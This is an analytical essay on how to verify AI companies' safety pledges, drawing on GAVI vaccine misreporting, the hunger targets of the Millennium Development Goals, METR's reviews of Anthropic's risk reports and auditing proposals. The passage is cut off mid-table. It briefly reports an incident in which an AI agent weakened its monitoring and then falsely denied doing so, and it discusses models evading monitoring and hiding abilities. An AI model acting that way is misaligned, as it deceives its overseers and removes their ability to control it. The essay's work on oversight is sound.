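*The Political Economy of Bad Data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of misreporting. Governments misreported vaccination figures to foreign donors, while in schools, head teachers misled the government ministries that paid them. The vaccine case was probably a mixture, since a clinic worker under pressure could have misled the government before the government misled the donor, GAVI. Sandefur and Glassman estimate that GAVI's payments led 41 African countries to overstate their vaccination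 coverage by about 5 per cent.

### From the product team to the board

An AI company has the same layers. Suppose it promises that filters will screen every request for help with biological weapons. The product team runs the filters, the safety team collects the results, and the board approves a public statement that the filters cover 100 per cent of requests.

If the product team forgot to connect the filters to a new service, the board, like the education ministry, publishes a false number that it believes. If the board knows about the missing service and publishes 100 per cent anyway, it is acting like a government overcharging GAVI. An outsider sees the same false number in both cases. The remedies differ because a board that has been fooled should want better checks and will pay for them, while a board that is lying will try to keep checkers out.

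A company's risk assessment can be wrong without anyone lying. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk assessment, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The company then judged that the risk from known chemical and biological weapons had been higher than it had stated.

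Small exaggerations also compound as a number moves through a company. If the product team, the safety team and the staff who write for the board each round a figure up by 10 per cent, the published figure will be a third too high.

A company can remedy this with its own equivalent of a household survey. Each week, the safety team can send test requests to every service and count how many the filters stop, without relying on the product team's records. The team should report the result directly to the board, and nobody's bonus should depend on that result. Independent checks matter more as AI agents take over some of the work and report on it themselves. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, an agent weakened its monitoring and then falsely denied having done so.

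### When a false number pays

Better checks inside a company do little to stop a board that wants to deceive. Such a board will report honestly only if it expects to lose more by lying than it would gain.

Let *G* be what a company gains from a false report, *p* the chance that someone detects it, and *F* the penalty. If the company keeps the gain either way, a false report is worth on average

G − p·F

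and an honest one is worth nothing extra. Honesty is therefore the better choice when

p·F > G

The deterrence condition is that the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection must exceed the gain from cheating. If the gain is $2 million and the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than $20 million. Making a cheat return the money is never enough on its own. A government that invented 100,000 children would get $2 million from GAVI, and with a one in ten chance of having to repay it, the government would still gain $1.8 million on average.

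California's SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on how serious it is. New York's law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum fine of 3 per cent of global turnover also applies to companies that give the AI Office misleading information.

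In the earlier threshold example, a company would lose $200 million in sales if it delayed a release. The table shows the largest gain each penalty could deter, assuming a single violation and, for the EU, a company with a turnover of $50 billion.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Largest gain deterred if p = 20% | Largest gain deterred if p = 50% | Chance of detection needed to deter a $200 million gain |
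|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $200,000 | $500,000 | Impossible |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | $600,000 | $1.5 million | Impossible |
| EU | $1.5 billion | $300 million | $750 million | Just over 13% |

California's fine would be too small even if detection were certain. At a detection rate of 20 per cent, the state would have to prove more than 1,000 separate violations for the total fines to be large enough. The fine is better suited to smaller duties. If a company could save $100,000 in staff time by not publishing a required report, a $1 million fine would deter it as long as the chance of detection was above 10 per cent.

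A company that lies risks more than the fine. It may lose customers, and if it is publicly listed, investors it deceived about safety can sue over the effect on its share price. The lie may also be more likely to come out than it seems, because many employees usually know about a serious lie. If 20 people know and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, and this protection may do more than the law's fines to keep companies honest.

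None of this deters hollow compliance. An employee who sees a team run 40 nearly identical tests has no crime to report, and *p* is close to zero because there is no false statement to detect. Strong penalties for lying could even push a company to choose easy numbers that it can report truthfully.

### How AI companies are checked now

Most checking of AI companies starts with what they report about themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new model, including how far they used outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators, and Illinois's audit requirement does not begin until 2028.

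The EU has stronger powers. Its Code generally calls for outside evaluators, and the AI Office can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model. This is much closer to a household survey, since the office does not have to accept the company's measurements. The powers are only a few months old, though.

Outside testing has grown, but mostly on the companies' terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators could use a model only as an ordinary customer could. They usually tested it once, under a confidential contract, and companies often updated their systems afterwards without another outside test. Few evaluators examined how companies made safety decisions. Companies took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

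Brundage and colleagues propose replacing this with frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts see confidential information, check the company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They define four AI Assurance Levels because audits vary so much in depth.

| Level | What the audit can establish | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
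| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best existing practice; proposed as the baseline for all advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | Proposed as the next goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | More of the company's systems and processes, taking less for granted | Not yet feasible |
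| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditors about anything important | Not yet feasible |

GAVI's audits would rank low on such a scale because they relied on registers that the clinics filled in themselves. An AI audit that confirmed 40 evaluations from the company's own logs would rank low for the same reason. For a released model, outsiders can do better by running their own tests, as red teams already do when they measure the time to a jailbreak. Outsiders can't do this for models that a company uses only internally, or to check what happened during training.

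Under the proposal, each audit finding would also state the assumptions it depends on and expire when one of them no longer held, for example because the company had changed the model. This seems a sensible rule for any AI pledge that relies on an audit. The levels make it easier to see how little most current audits can establish. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably benefit from more demand for audits, but that is not a reason to reject the levels.

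### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed public record of outside checking is for Anthropic, whose risk assessments METR has reviewed several times. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's case that its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, drawing on an unredacted draft. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach AAL-1. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended the approach to AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in the pilot study.

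A review from May 2026 shows what an expert can add to a simple check of the figures. In February, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no", a counting error that a careful accountant could have found.

METR's other criticisms took more knowledge of AI to make. The survey was small and its answer options were too coarse. Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. And Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests,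 had since shown that the model could not do the work.

In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is hardly an independent check on whether Claude is safe.

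In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

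It matters why a risk is low, because limited capability is temporary. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of trying to cause a disaster and a 1 per cent chance of being able to, and its safeguards have a 50 per cent chance of failing. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.05 per cent. If the next model has a 20 per cent chance of being able to, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1 per cent, twenty times as high. A company could truthfully report low risk every year without improving its safeguards, until a more capable model raised the risk. A pledge to keep risk low should therefore also require the company to show how much of the reduction comes from its safeguards.

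This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the assessment, so they could judge its argument but not inspect the monitoring. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but it did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Just under a factor of two

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and METR interviewed Anthropic's staff. The result mattered because a doubling in the speed of progress can trigger Anthropic's research threshold.

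Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

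The public statement left readers more confident than the company was, though it was not false. METR's own central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range is too wide to show that a model is below a threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. There would have been little dispute about whether they had crossed it under the rule that a threshold counts as crossed unless the company can rule it out.

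### The objection from secrecy

METR explains in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk, so readers have to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and arguably a safety concern too, but a company that wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

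Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra says readers could then tell a rigorous investigator from a friendly one, and rival companies could learn from one another's methods. Cotra also thinks that talk of verification is premature, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to prove or disprove. This is a good argument for making the claims more precise, but it does not apply to pledges about hours, deadlines or shares of computing power, which an auditor can check today.

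When the evidence has to stay secret, the contract can at least keep the result from being hidden too. Letting companies veto publication is especially damaging. If half of all reviews are critical and companies block four out of five of those, 83 per cent of published reviews will be favourable, and readers won't be able to tell why. For the November assessment, METR had a right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material, so readers could at least discount the conclusions accordingly.

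A second safeguard is to let someone else see the full version. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted audits to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Mowshowitz supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be slower and more hostile, but it would not depend on the company's consent.

### The cost of checking

Checking every evaluation would be expensive, but an auditor can learn a lot by repeating a small random sample. Suppose a company reports 40 evaluations, and ten of them would give a clearly different result if someone repeated them properly. An auditor who repeats five, chosen at random, has a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Repeating ten raises the chance to 96 per cent. The auditor must choose the sample after the company has reported, or the company will run those evaluations carefully and neglect the rest.

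The vaccine case suggests that not checking can cost more than checking. If a national survey cost $1 million, one in each of the 51 countries would have cost $51 million, compared with about $140 million in excess payments. Governments and donors had already run many of the surveys for other purposes, so GAVI could have compared the figures before it paid. AI regulators could similarly start with existing evidence, such as published jailbreak tests and companies' incident reports.

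### Auditors who need their clients

An auditor who relies on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounting frauds continued while they were being audited, as warnings about audit firms that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that companies be unable to shop around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit.

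Experimental evidence suggests that changing who pays auditors can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, so it cannot show which mattered most, but a regulator could adopt all of them together for AI.

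METR takes no cash from AI companies for its reviews, but its independence is still in dispute. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR accepts free access to the companies' models, which would otherwise cost it a great deal, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, though it is conjecture that the foundation meant the money to reach METR.

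The last point is the most serious because it would apply to any evaluator, however honest. METR's published criticisms count against the idea that it is merely a sympathetic evaluator, but nobody can know what it would have written if its access had been secure. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission for access does depend on it operationally. A fixed two-year contract, with public notice if the company ends it early, would reduce this dependence, and a legal right of access would largely remove it.

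### Too few people

A law cannot create qualified auditors just by requiring audits. Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. Teams of the same size at five companies would take 30 of them, leaving about five people to develop new tests or work at a sixth company.

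Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture. Other companies may soon need auditors too. Anthropic describes a White House agreement in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and the Illinois law will require auditors. If demand grows faster than expertise, firms that know little about AI will probably do the audits using checklists. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a public body to oversee them, which could keep out the worst auditors but would not train new ones quickly.

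Few people understand the models well enough to check safety work on them, but a company can make this shortage less harmful by writing its pledge so that different people can check different parts. Ordinary accountants can confirm from payroll records that red-teamers worked 3,000 hours, from invoices how many chips a safety team used, and from two dates whether an incident report was late. The experts would then be free to judge whether the red-teamers were any good and whether a test that found nothing could have found a problem.

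## Changing the baseline, the definition or the promise

An auditor can confirm that a company met its target without noticing that the company changed it. Suppose a company promises to halve the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed against its models, from 20 per cent to 10. A year later the share is 14 per cent, but the company can still claim success in three ways. It can change the baseline to an older model's 30 per cent, which raises the target to 15. It can change the definition of a jailbreak attempt to exclude attacks that take more than one message, which lowers the measured share to 9 per cent. Or it can change the promise to "15 per cent or less".

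Any of these changes could be honest, since the original 20 per cent may have been a mistake. One way to check is to apply the new rule to the old data. If leaving out longer attacks also lowers the starting figure from 20 to 13 per cent, the target becomes 6.5 per cent, and a result of 9 per cent misses it.

It also matters whether the company would have made the same change if the change had made the target harder to reach. Nobody can observe this directly, but a company is easier to believe if it set its rules for revisions before it knew the results, or if its past revisions have made some targets harder and others easier.

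### Four promises to halve hunger

At the 1996 World Food Summit, 186 governments pledged to reduce the number of undernourished people to half its "present level" by 2015. The Millennium Declaration kept the 2015 deadline but pledged to halve the proportion of people suffering from hunger instead. The Millennium Development Goals then measured the reduction from 1990, and only in developing countries. In *The Hunger Games* (2016), the philosopher Thomas Pogge calculated how many hungry people each version would have allowed in 2015.

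| Version | What governments promised to halve | Hungry people allowed in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| World Food Summit, 1996 | The number of people, from 1996 | 395 million |
| Millennium Declaration, 2000 | The share of the world's people, from 2000 | 492 million |
| MDGs, 2001 | The share of people in developing countries, from 1990 | 600 million |
| MDGs after a revision of the data in 2012 | The same, with a higher estimate for 1990 | 705 million |

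The new wording therefore allowed about 205 million more hungry people, and the new data another 105 million. The arithmetic behind the third row is simple. If H people are hungry at the start and the population grows from P₀ to P₁, halving the proportion allows

½ · H · P₁/P₀

hungry people at the end. The population of developing countries was expected to grow by 42 per cent between 1990 and 2015, so governments could "halve" hunger while the number of hungry people fell by only 29 per cent.

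In his 2003 lecture *The First UN Millennium Development Goal*, Pogge did the same calculation for extreme poverty. Halving the number of poor people in 2000 would have left 585 million in 2015. Switching to a proportion adds 109 million to that, moving the baseline back to 1990 adds 189 million, and leaving out rich countries adds 54 million. The baseline change had the largest effect, partly because it counted China's rapid progress in the 1990s. On this measure, East Asia and the Pacific had already halved extreme poverty by 1999, a year before governments promised to do it.

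The figure of 395 million is open to dispute because other accounts use 1990–92 as the baseline for the Rome pledge. Chatham House's *Counting Hunger* (2003) starts from 818 million people, which gives a limit of 409 million, and The Conversation's *Hunger games* starts from 839 million, which gives about 420 million. With either starting figure, the MDGs allowed at least 180 million more hungry people than the Rome pledge did.

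The proportion of people who are hungry is reasonable to measure because it reflects a person's chance of going hungry. Pogge accepts this and objects only that governments made the promise easier to keep while still presenting it as the same promise.

### The case for 1990

Defenders of the 1990 baseline have a better reply than the lack of data for 2000. In the International Poverty Centre's *MDGs* (2007), Jan Vandemoortele, who co-chaired the UN group that put the goals together, explains that most of the targets extended the global trends of the 1970s and 1980s over the 25 years from 1990 to 2015. Halving something over 25 years requires a fall of 2.7 per cent a year, compared with 4.5 per cent over 15 years. On his account, a 2000 baseline would have required progress to speed up sharply rather than continue at its past rate.

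In the text of the Declaration that McArthur reproduces, the phrase "current rates" applies only to child and maternal mortality, though Pogge treats it as covering hunger. The hunger and poverty targets in that text have no baseline, so UN officials had to choose one for hunger. For child mortality, they replaced the baseline that governments had agreed. A country with 90 deaths per 1,000 births in 1990 and 75 in 2000 therefore had to get down to 30 instead of 25.

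The 1990 baseline was therefore defensible for hunger, but it weakened the target for child mortality. The UN could have avoided much of the later argument by publishing each target against both baselines, so that readers could see how much of the promised progress had already happened.

### The FAO's new hunger figures

In 2012, three years before the deadline, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) recalculated its hunger estimates back to 1990. *How We Count Hunger Matters* (2013) points out that the old figures showed hunger rising and the new ones showed it falling. Pogge calculates that, on the old figures, the hungry share of people in developing countries had fallen by about 20 per cent by 2010, half of what was needed by then. On the new figures, it had fallen by 40 per cent, exactly on schedule.

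Pogge suspects that politics played a part, because the FAO depends on governments for its money and governments wanted good news. The FAO said it made the changes because it had better data. A committee of governments had asked for a review in 2010, and experts who met in 2011 found the method basically sound but recommended using household surveys more. FAO (2012) published the effect of each change, in millions of people.

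| | 1990–92 | 2009 | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 833 | 866 | Up 33 |
| New population figures | +24 | −12 | Better by 36 |
| New data on people's heights | −21 | −27 | Better by 6 |
| New data on food supply | +12 | −66 | Better by 78 |
| Allowance for food lost before it reaches households | +111 | +125 | Worse by 14 |
| New statistical method | +23 | −33 | Better by 56 |
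| New estimate | 980 | 853 | Down 127 |

(The changes do not add up exactly because of rounding.) The allowance for lost food added far more people to the hunger count than any other change, and it made the trend slightly worse. Most of the improvement in the trend came from new data on food supply and population, which are hard to dismiss as spin. About a third came from the new statistical method, where the FAO had the most discretion.

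Pogge's comparison overstates the effect of the revision because it uses an old figure of 1,007 million for 2009, from the year when the FAO announced that world hunger had passed a billion. By 2011, before adopting the new method, the FAO had already lowered that figure to 866 million.

Pogge also suggests a general test. If people revise their methods without regard to the effect on the trend, about half of the revisions should make it look worse. All four changes to the hunger target (switching to a proportion, moving the baseline earlier, counting fewer countries and using new data) made it easier to reach. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, this would happen one time in 16. But Chatham House describes an earlier FAO revision, published in October 2002, that sharply reduced the estimated progress of the 1990s. Including that revision, four of the five changes were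 favourable. Chance alone would produce at least four favourable changes out of five 19 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence of bias.

Even after the revision, the hungry share of the population fell only from 23.3 to 12.9 per cent by 2015, short of the required half. Pogge's more serious criticism concerns the timing. By 2012 everyone could see which way a revision would move the result. Introducing the same new data in 1995 would have aroused far less suspicion.

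### Leaving the slums

The MDG target on slums was to achieve "a significant improvement in the lives of at least 100 million slum dwellers" by 2020, but it did not define a significant improvement. UN-Habitat, the UN agency for cities, counted people who no longer lived in slum conditions, such as lacking decent water or sanitation or having more than three people to a room. In 2010 it announced that 227 million people had left these conditions since 2000, more than twice the target and ten years early.

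UN-Habitat estimated that the number of people living in slums grew from about 777 million to 828 million over the same decade. If 227 million left and the total still rose by 51 million, about 278 million must have been born in slums or moved into them. Only those who left counted toward the target, which was also small, at about an eighth of the slum population in 2000.

The share of city dwellers in developing countries who lived in slums fell, but a change in what counted as a slum made the recorded fall larger than the real one. According to the UN's progress report for 2007, the figures for 1990 and 2001 counted every household with a pit latrine as a slum household, while those for 2005 counted only some of them. A household could therefore drop out of the count without any improvement in its housing or sanitation.

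An AI company could pledge to fix 100 security flaws a year. If it fixes 100 but its new products add 150, it will meet the pledge and end the year with 50 more flaws than before. A pledge to reduce the number of serious unfixed flaws would avoid this, provided the company kept looking for them.

### Which models count

A company or government can also change a safety pledge by changing which models it covers. Wang and colleagues record such a change in the White House commitments. In July 2023, the commitments covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the most advanced one made by "the company making the commitment".

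The change made the pledge stricter for companies behind the leaders. Suppose the industry's best model scores 80 on some scale and a smaller company's best scores 50. If the smaller company then builds a model that scores 60, the September wording covers it but the July wording does not. Without the change, several of the new signatories would have promised almost nothing.

The new wording could be looser for a leading company. Suppose it releases a model that scores 100 and then a cheaper one that scores 90. The second is more powerful than anything available in July 2023 but less powerful than the company's best, so the September wording excludes it, even though it may reach far more people. Whether the July wording covers the cheaper model depends on whether "current" refers to the date of the promise or the date of the release. A threshold based on a fixed level of ability, or on the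 computing power used in training, would cover both models and avoid the dispute over what "current" means.

### An "experimental" release

In 2025, a public dispute arose over what counts as a release. On 25 March, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, labelled "experimental", and within days anyone could use it for free. Google had signed the White House commitments, under which companies publish safety reports for "all new significant model public releases", but it had not published one for this model. It told the news site TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental.

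Google published a short model card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April, 34 days after the launch. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made around the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments.

Google's position had some merit, because companies need to try out unfinished models and neither set of commitments defined a public release or gave a deadline in days. But people can misuse a model whatever its label. A trial with 50 selected testers creates a much smaller risk than one open to everybody, so the duty to report should depend on how many people outside the company can use the model. For example, a pledge could require the report by the day that number passes 1,000.

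California's SB 53 comes close to this because it requires reports by the day of deployment. It defines deployment as making a model available to others, except when the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company might still try to use that exception for an "experimental" launch, although it would be hard to argue that millions of free users were given access mainly to evaluate the model.

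### How the UN revises the SDG indicators

The SDG system makes it hard to change the promise itself, because statisticians can adjust only the indicators. They make small refinements each year, with larger reviews in 2020 and 2025. But replacing an indicator can change what a government has to do to show progress.

The 2020 review made 36 major changes, including eight additions, and left the framework with 231 indicators, according to Down To Earth's *Sustainable Development Goals* (2020). Some of the changes clearly improved the framework. Before the review, for instance, the climate goal had no indicator for a country's total greenhouse gas emissions.

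Other changes are more doubtful. Target 12.a is to help developing countries build scientific and technological capacity for sustainable consumption and production. Its first indicator was the amount of support they received for research on this. The review replaced it with the amount of renewable power capacity installed per person, which is easier to measure. But a country that builds a solar farm with its own money raises the new indicator without receiving any help. The statisticians also deleted the only indicator for target 11.c, on helping the poorest countries construct resilient buildings from local materials, and found no replacement, so the target remains but nobody can check progress towards it.

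The expert group set stricter rules for the 2025 review before inviting proposals, as IAEG-SDGs' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2024) describes. It agreed its principles in November 2022 and its detailed criteria in October 2023, then invited proposals in April 2024. The framework had to stay roughly the same size. A proposed indicator needed an agreed method and data for at least 40 per cent of countries and of the population in the regions where it was relevant. If the group deleted a target's only indicator, it had to propose a replacement.

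These rules stopped most proposed changes. Of 68 proposals, 15 went to public consultation, which drew more than 700 responses. Eleven reached the UN Statistical Commission: two replacements, six revisions and three additions. The group also gave reasons for rejecting proposals. For example, the UN's *List of 2025 Comprehensive Review proposals* records that one on food insecurity failed because it was unclear whether an agreed method existed. The official list of indicators also serves as a change log, because the UN's *Statistical Annex* (2025) cites the document behind each year's refinements.

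### The indicator that nearly disappeared

Indicator 4.1.1a measures the share of children in the second or third year of school who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics. In October 2023 the expert group moved it from Tier I to Tier II because too few countries had data. The Global Partnership for Education warned in its *Statement on the downgrade of SDG 4.1.1a to a Tier 2 indicator* that the group planned to eliminate all Tier II indicators in 2025. Montoya and Crouch (2024) also pointed to the rule requiring data for 40 per cent of countries. Devex reported in *An SDG indicator on education is safe, but the fight isn't over* that the news panicked some people in education.

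The indicator stayed in the framework after the 2025 review, which deleted nothing outright. IAEG-SDGs recommended keeping even the indicators with little or no data until 2030. The 40 per cent rule was a condition for proposals and did not require removing existing indicators. Eliminating all of Tier II would have removed 62 of the 231 indicators, more than a quarter of the framework.

The scare did some good if it pushed countries and donors to pay for more tests. But under a rule that deletes indicators for lack of data, a country that dislikes its reading scores could stop testing and hope that others do the same. An industry pledge that dropped any evaluation most companies failed to report would have the same flaw. If companies stop reporting a test that is still useful, the pledge should treat the missing result as a failure.

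### Safety frameworks that got weaker

AI companies have revised their safety frameworks much less formally. xAI and Google DeepMind published revisions in 2025 while Stelling and colleagues were scoring their frameworks, which allowed a line-by-line comparison of the old and new versions.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams will test the safeguards | Outside red teams may receive unredacted documents |
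| xAI | Will notify law enforcement immediately | May notify law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for speeding up AI research gives an example of twice the 2020–2024 rate | Threshold refers only to "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Will update its safety case through red-teaming and new threat models | May update it if monitoring makes this necessary |
| Google DeepMind | Names three councils that oversee decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

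Google DeepMind also added a provision that lets it consider how much risk its model adds to that of competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Neither company published a change log or reasons for these changes. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it had dropped its pledge to pause.

As Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company can strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes. xAI had called its earlier version a draft, and the changes did not all go in the same direction, since Google DeepMind's new version added a threshold for harmful manipulation. But an outsider who reads "may notify" where the company once promised immediate notice cannot tell whether it learned something or just wanted more freedom.

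SB 53 now requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code asks signatories to log how and why they changed their frameworks, though the log goes to the AI Office and not necessarily to the public. Neither rule prevents a company from weakening its framework, as long as it explains the change.

### Rules for revising a pledge

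These cases suggest that a company should publish old and new results together, as the FAO did. When it replaces an evaluation, it can run both versions on at least one model. If the old test gives 14 per cent and the new one 9, readers will know that a fall from 14 to 9 in the next report is no improvement. Even if the old test has stopped being informative, perhaps because its questions have leaked into training data, running it one last time takes little work and links the two series.

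The company should also give its reasons before it knows whether the change will help. The expert group set a good example by fixing its criteria before anyone submitted a proposal. A pledge could require 30 days' notice before any change and forbid changes between the start of a model's safety tests and its release. SB 53's 30-day limit starts when the change is made, so the model may already be on sale by the time the company gives its reasons.

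A company should need an outside body's approval to loosen its pledge, but should be free to tighten it at once. Many changes loosen a pledge in some ways and tighten it in others, so a simple check is to apply the old and new rules to the company's last five models. If the old rule would have required extra safeguards for three of them and the new rule for only two, the company needs approval, even if the new rule is stricter in other ways. The UN Statistical Commission has a similar approval role for the SDGs, although its members represent the governments whose progress the indicators measure. An AI regulator, or a panel that the company cannot dismiss, would be more independent.

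Finally, each pledge should have an expiry date, so that the company has to review it before it becomes useless. The old wording should stay in force after that date until the company publishes an approved replacement. Otherwise, the company could get rid of a pledge by waiting for it to expire.

### The need to change quickly

The strongest objection to these rules is that AI changes too fast for them. Pogge would allow no change of method during a measurement period, so that nobody could suspect a hidden motive. Over the 25 years of the MDGs, that would have meant reporting hunger from population figures that everyone knew to be wrong. The problem would be worse for AI, because its tests go out of date much faster. Stelling and colleagues report the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. They accept that flexible frameworks may suit companies that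 are still learning to manage risk, but add that this flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to its commitments.

Shorter periods remove much of this conflict. The WHO and UNICEF introduced their stricter water indicator at the start of the SDGs rather than in the last years of the MDGs, so nobody could mistake it for an attempt to rescue a failing target. An AI company could likewise keep its definitions unchanged for six months at a time, to match the risk reports that the EU's Code already requires, and revise them between periods.

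Some changes can't wait even that long. If a faulty test wrongly flags a harmless model the week before its release, a ban on changes would needlessly delay a useful product. The company could apply the new rule provisionally if it published the results under both rules and the outside body decided within, say, 30 days. If the body rejected the change, the company would have to add the safeguards that the old rule required or withdraw the model. A dangerous model could do harm in those 30 days, so for the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, it seems better to accept the delay.

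If a company can tighten a pledge freely but needs permission to loosen it, a cautious lawyer will advise against tightening it, and companies may promise less to begin with. One solution is a trial period. The company could announce that a stricter threshold is experimental for its first six months, during which it could return to the previous threshold if it published its reason. The "experimental" label would apply only to the stricter threshold, so the company would still have the same duty to report on the model.

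## A sample commitment, built and tested step by step

An invented but typical pledge reads, "Before each major release we will run 50 evaluations and 1,000 hours of red-teaming, and we will not deploy a model above our danger threshold." The company alone decides what counts as a major release, an evaluation or a danger threshold, so it could keep this pledge and learn very little about its model.

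A designer can rebuild the pledge in seven steps: state the risk claim, choose the measure closest to it, list the shortcuts, make those shortcuts harder to take, name who will check the result, tie the result to a decision, and set the rule for revising the pledge.

### From a claim to a measure

A reader who sees "50 evaluations" presumably concludes that the model is unlikely to help anyone cause a disaster. The designer should write that conclusion as a claim that could turn out to be false. Here the claim is that a person without specialist training cannot use the released model to get much closer to making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure, and that the model does not evade its developer's monitoring. This claim already rules out some hollow work, since 50 biology quizzes would test only one of the three areas.

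A trial in which some novices attempt dangerous tasks with the model and others without it would measure the claim most directly. Such trials are slow, and Anthropic found the results of one ambiguous. The next best measure is how long skilled testers need to cause a serious failure in the final version. For weapons and cyberattacks, a serious failure is a correct answer to any task on a list that experts fixed in advance. For monitoring, it is the model avoiding or disabling the monitoring without setting off an alarm. Testers can measure ability first and skip the long test wherever they can rule out a dangerous ability, since a model that lacks the ability does not need safeguards against it.

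One option is the earlier rule of 300 clean hours in a row, which is evidence of at least 100 hours per failure under the 3/N bound. But unless the rule limits the number of attempts, a company can keep restarting the count until it gets a clean run by luck. If testers cause a failure every 100 hours on average, each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of staying clean, and the company can expect to succeed after about 1,900 hours.

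| Average time to a serious failure | Passes with 300 hours, unlimited attempts | Passes with 300 hours, three attempts | Passes with 400 hours, three attempts |
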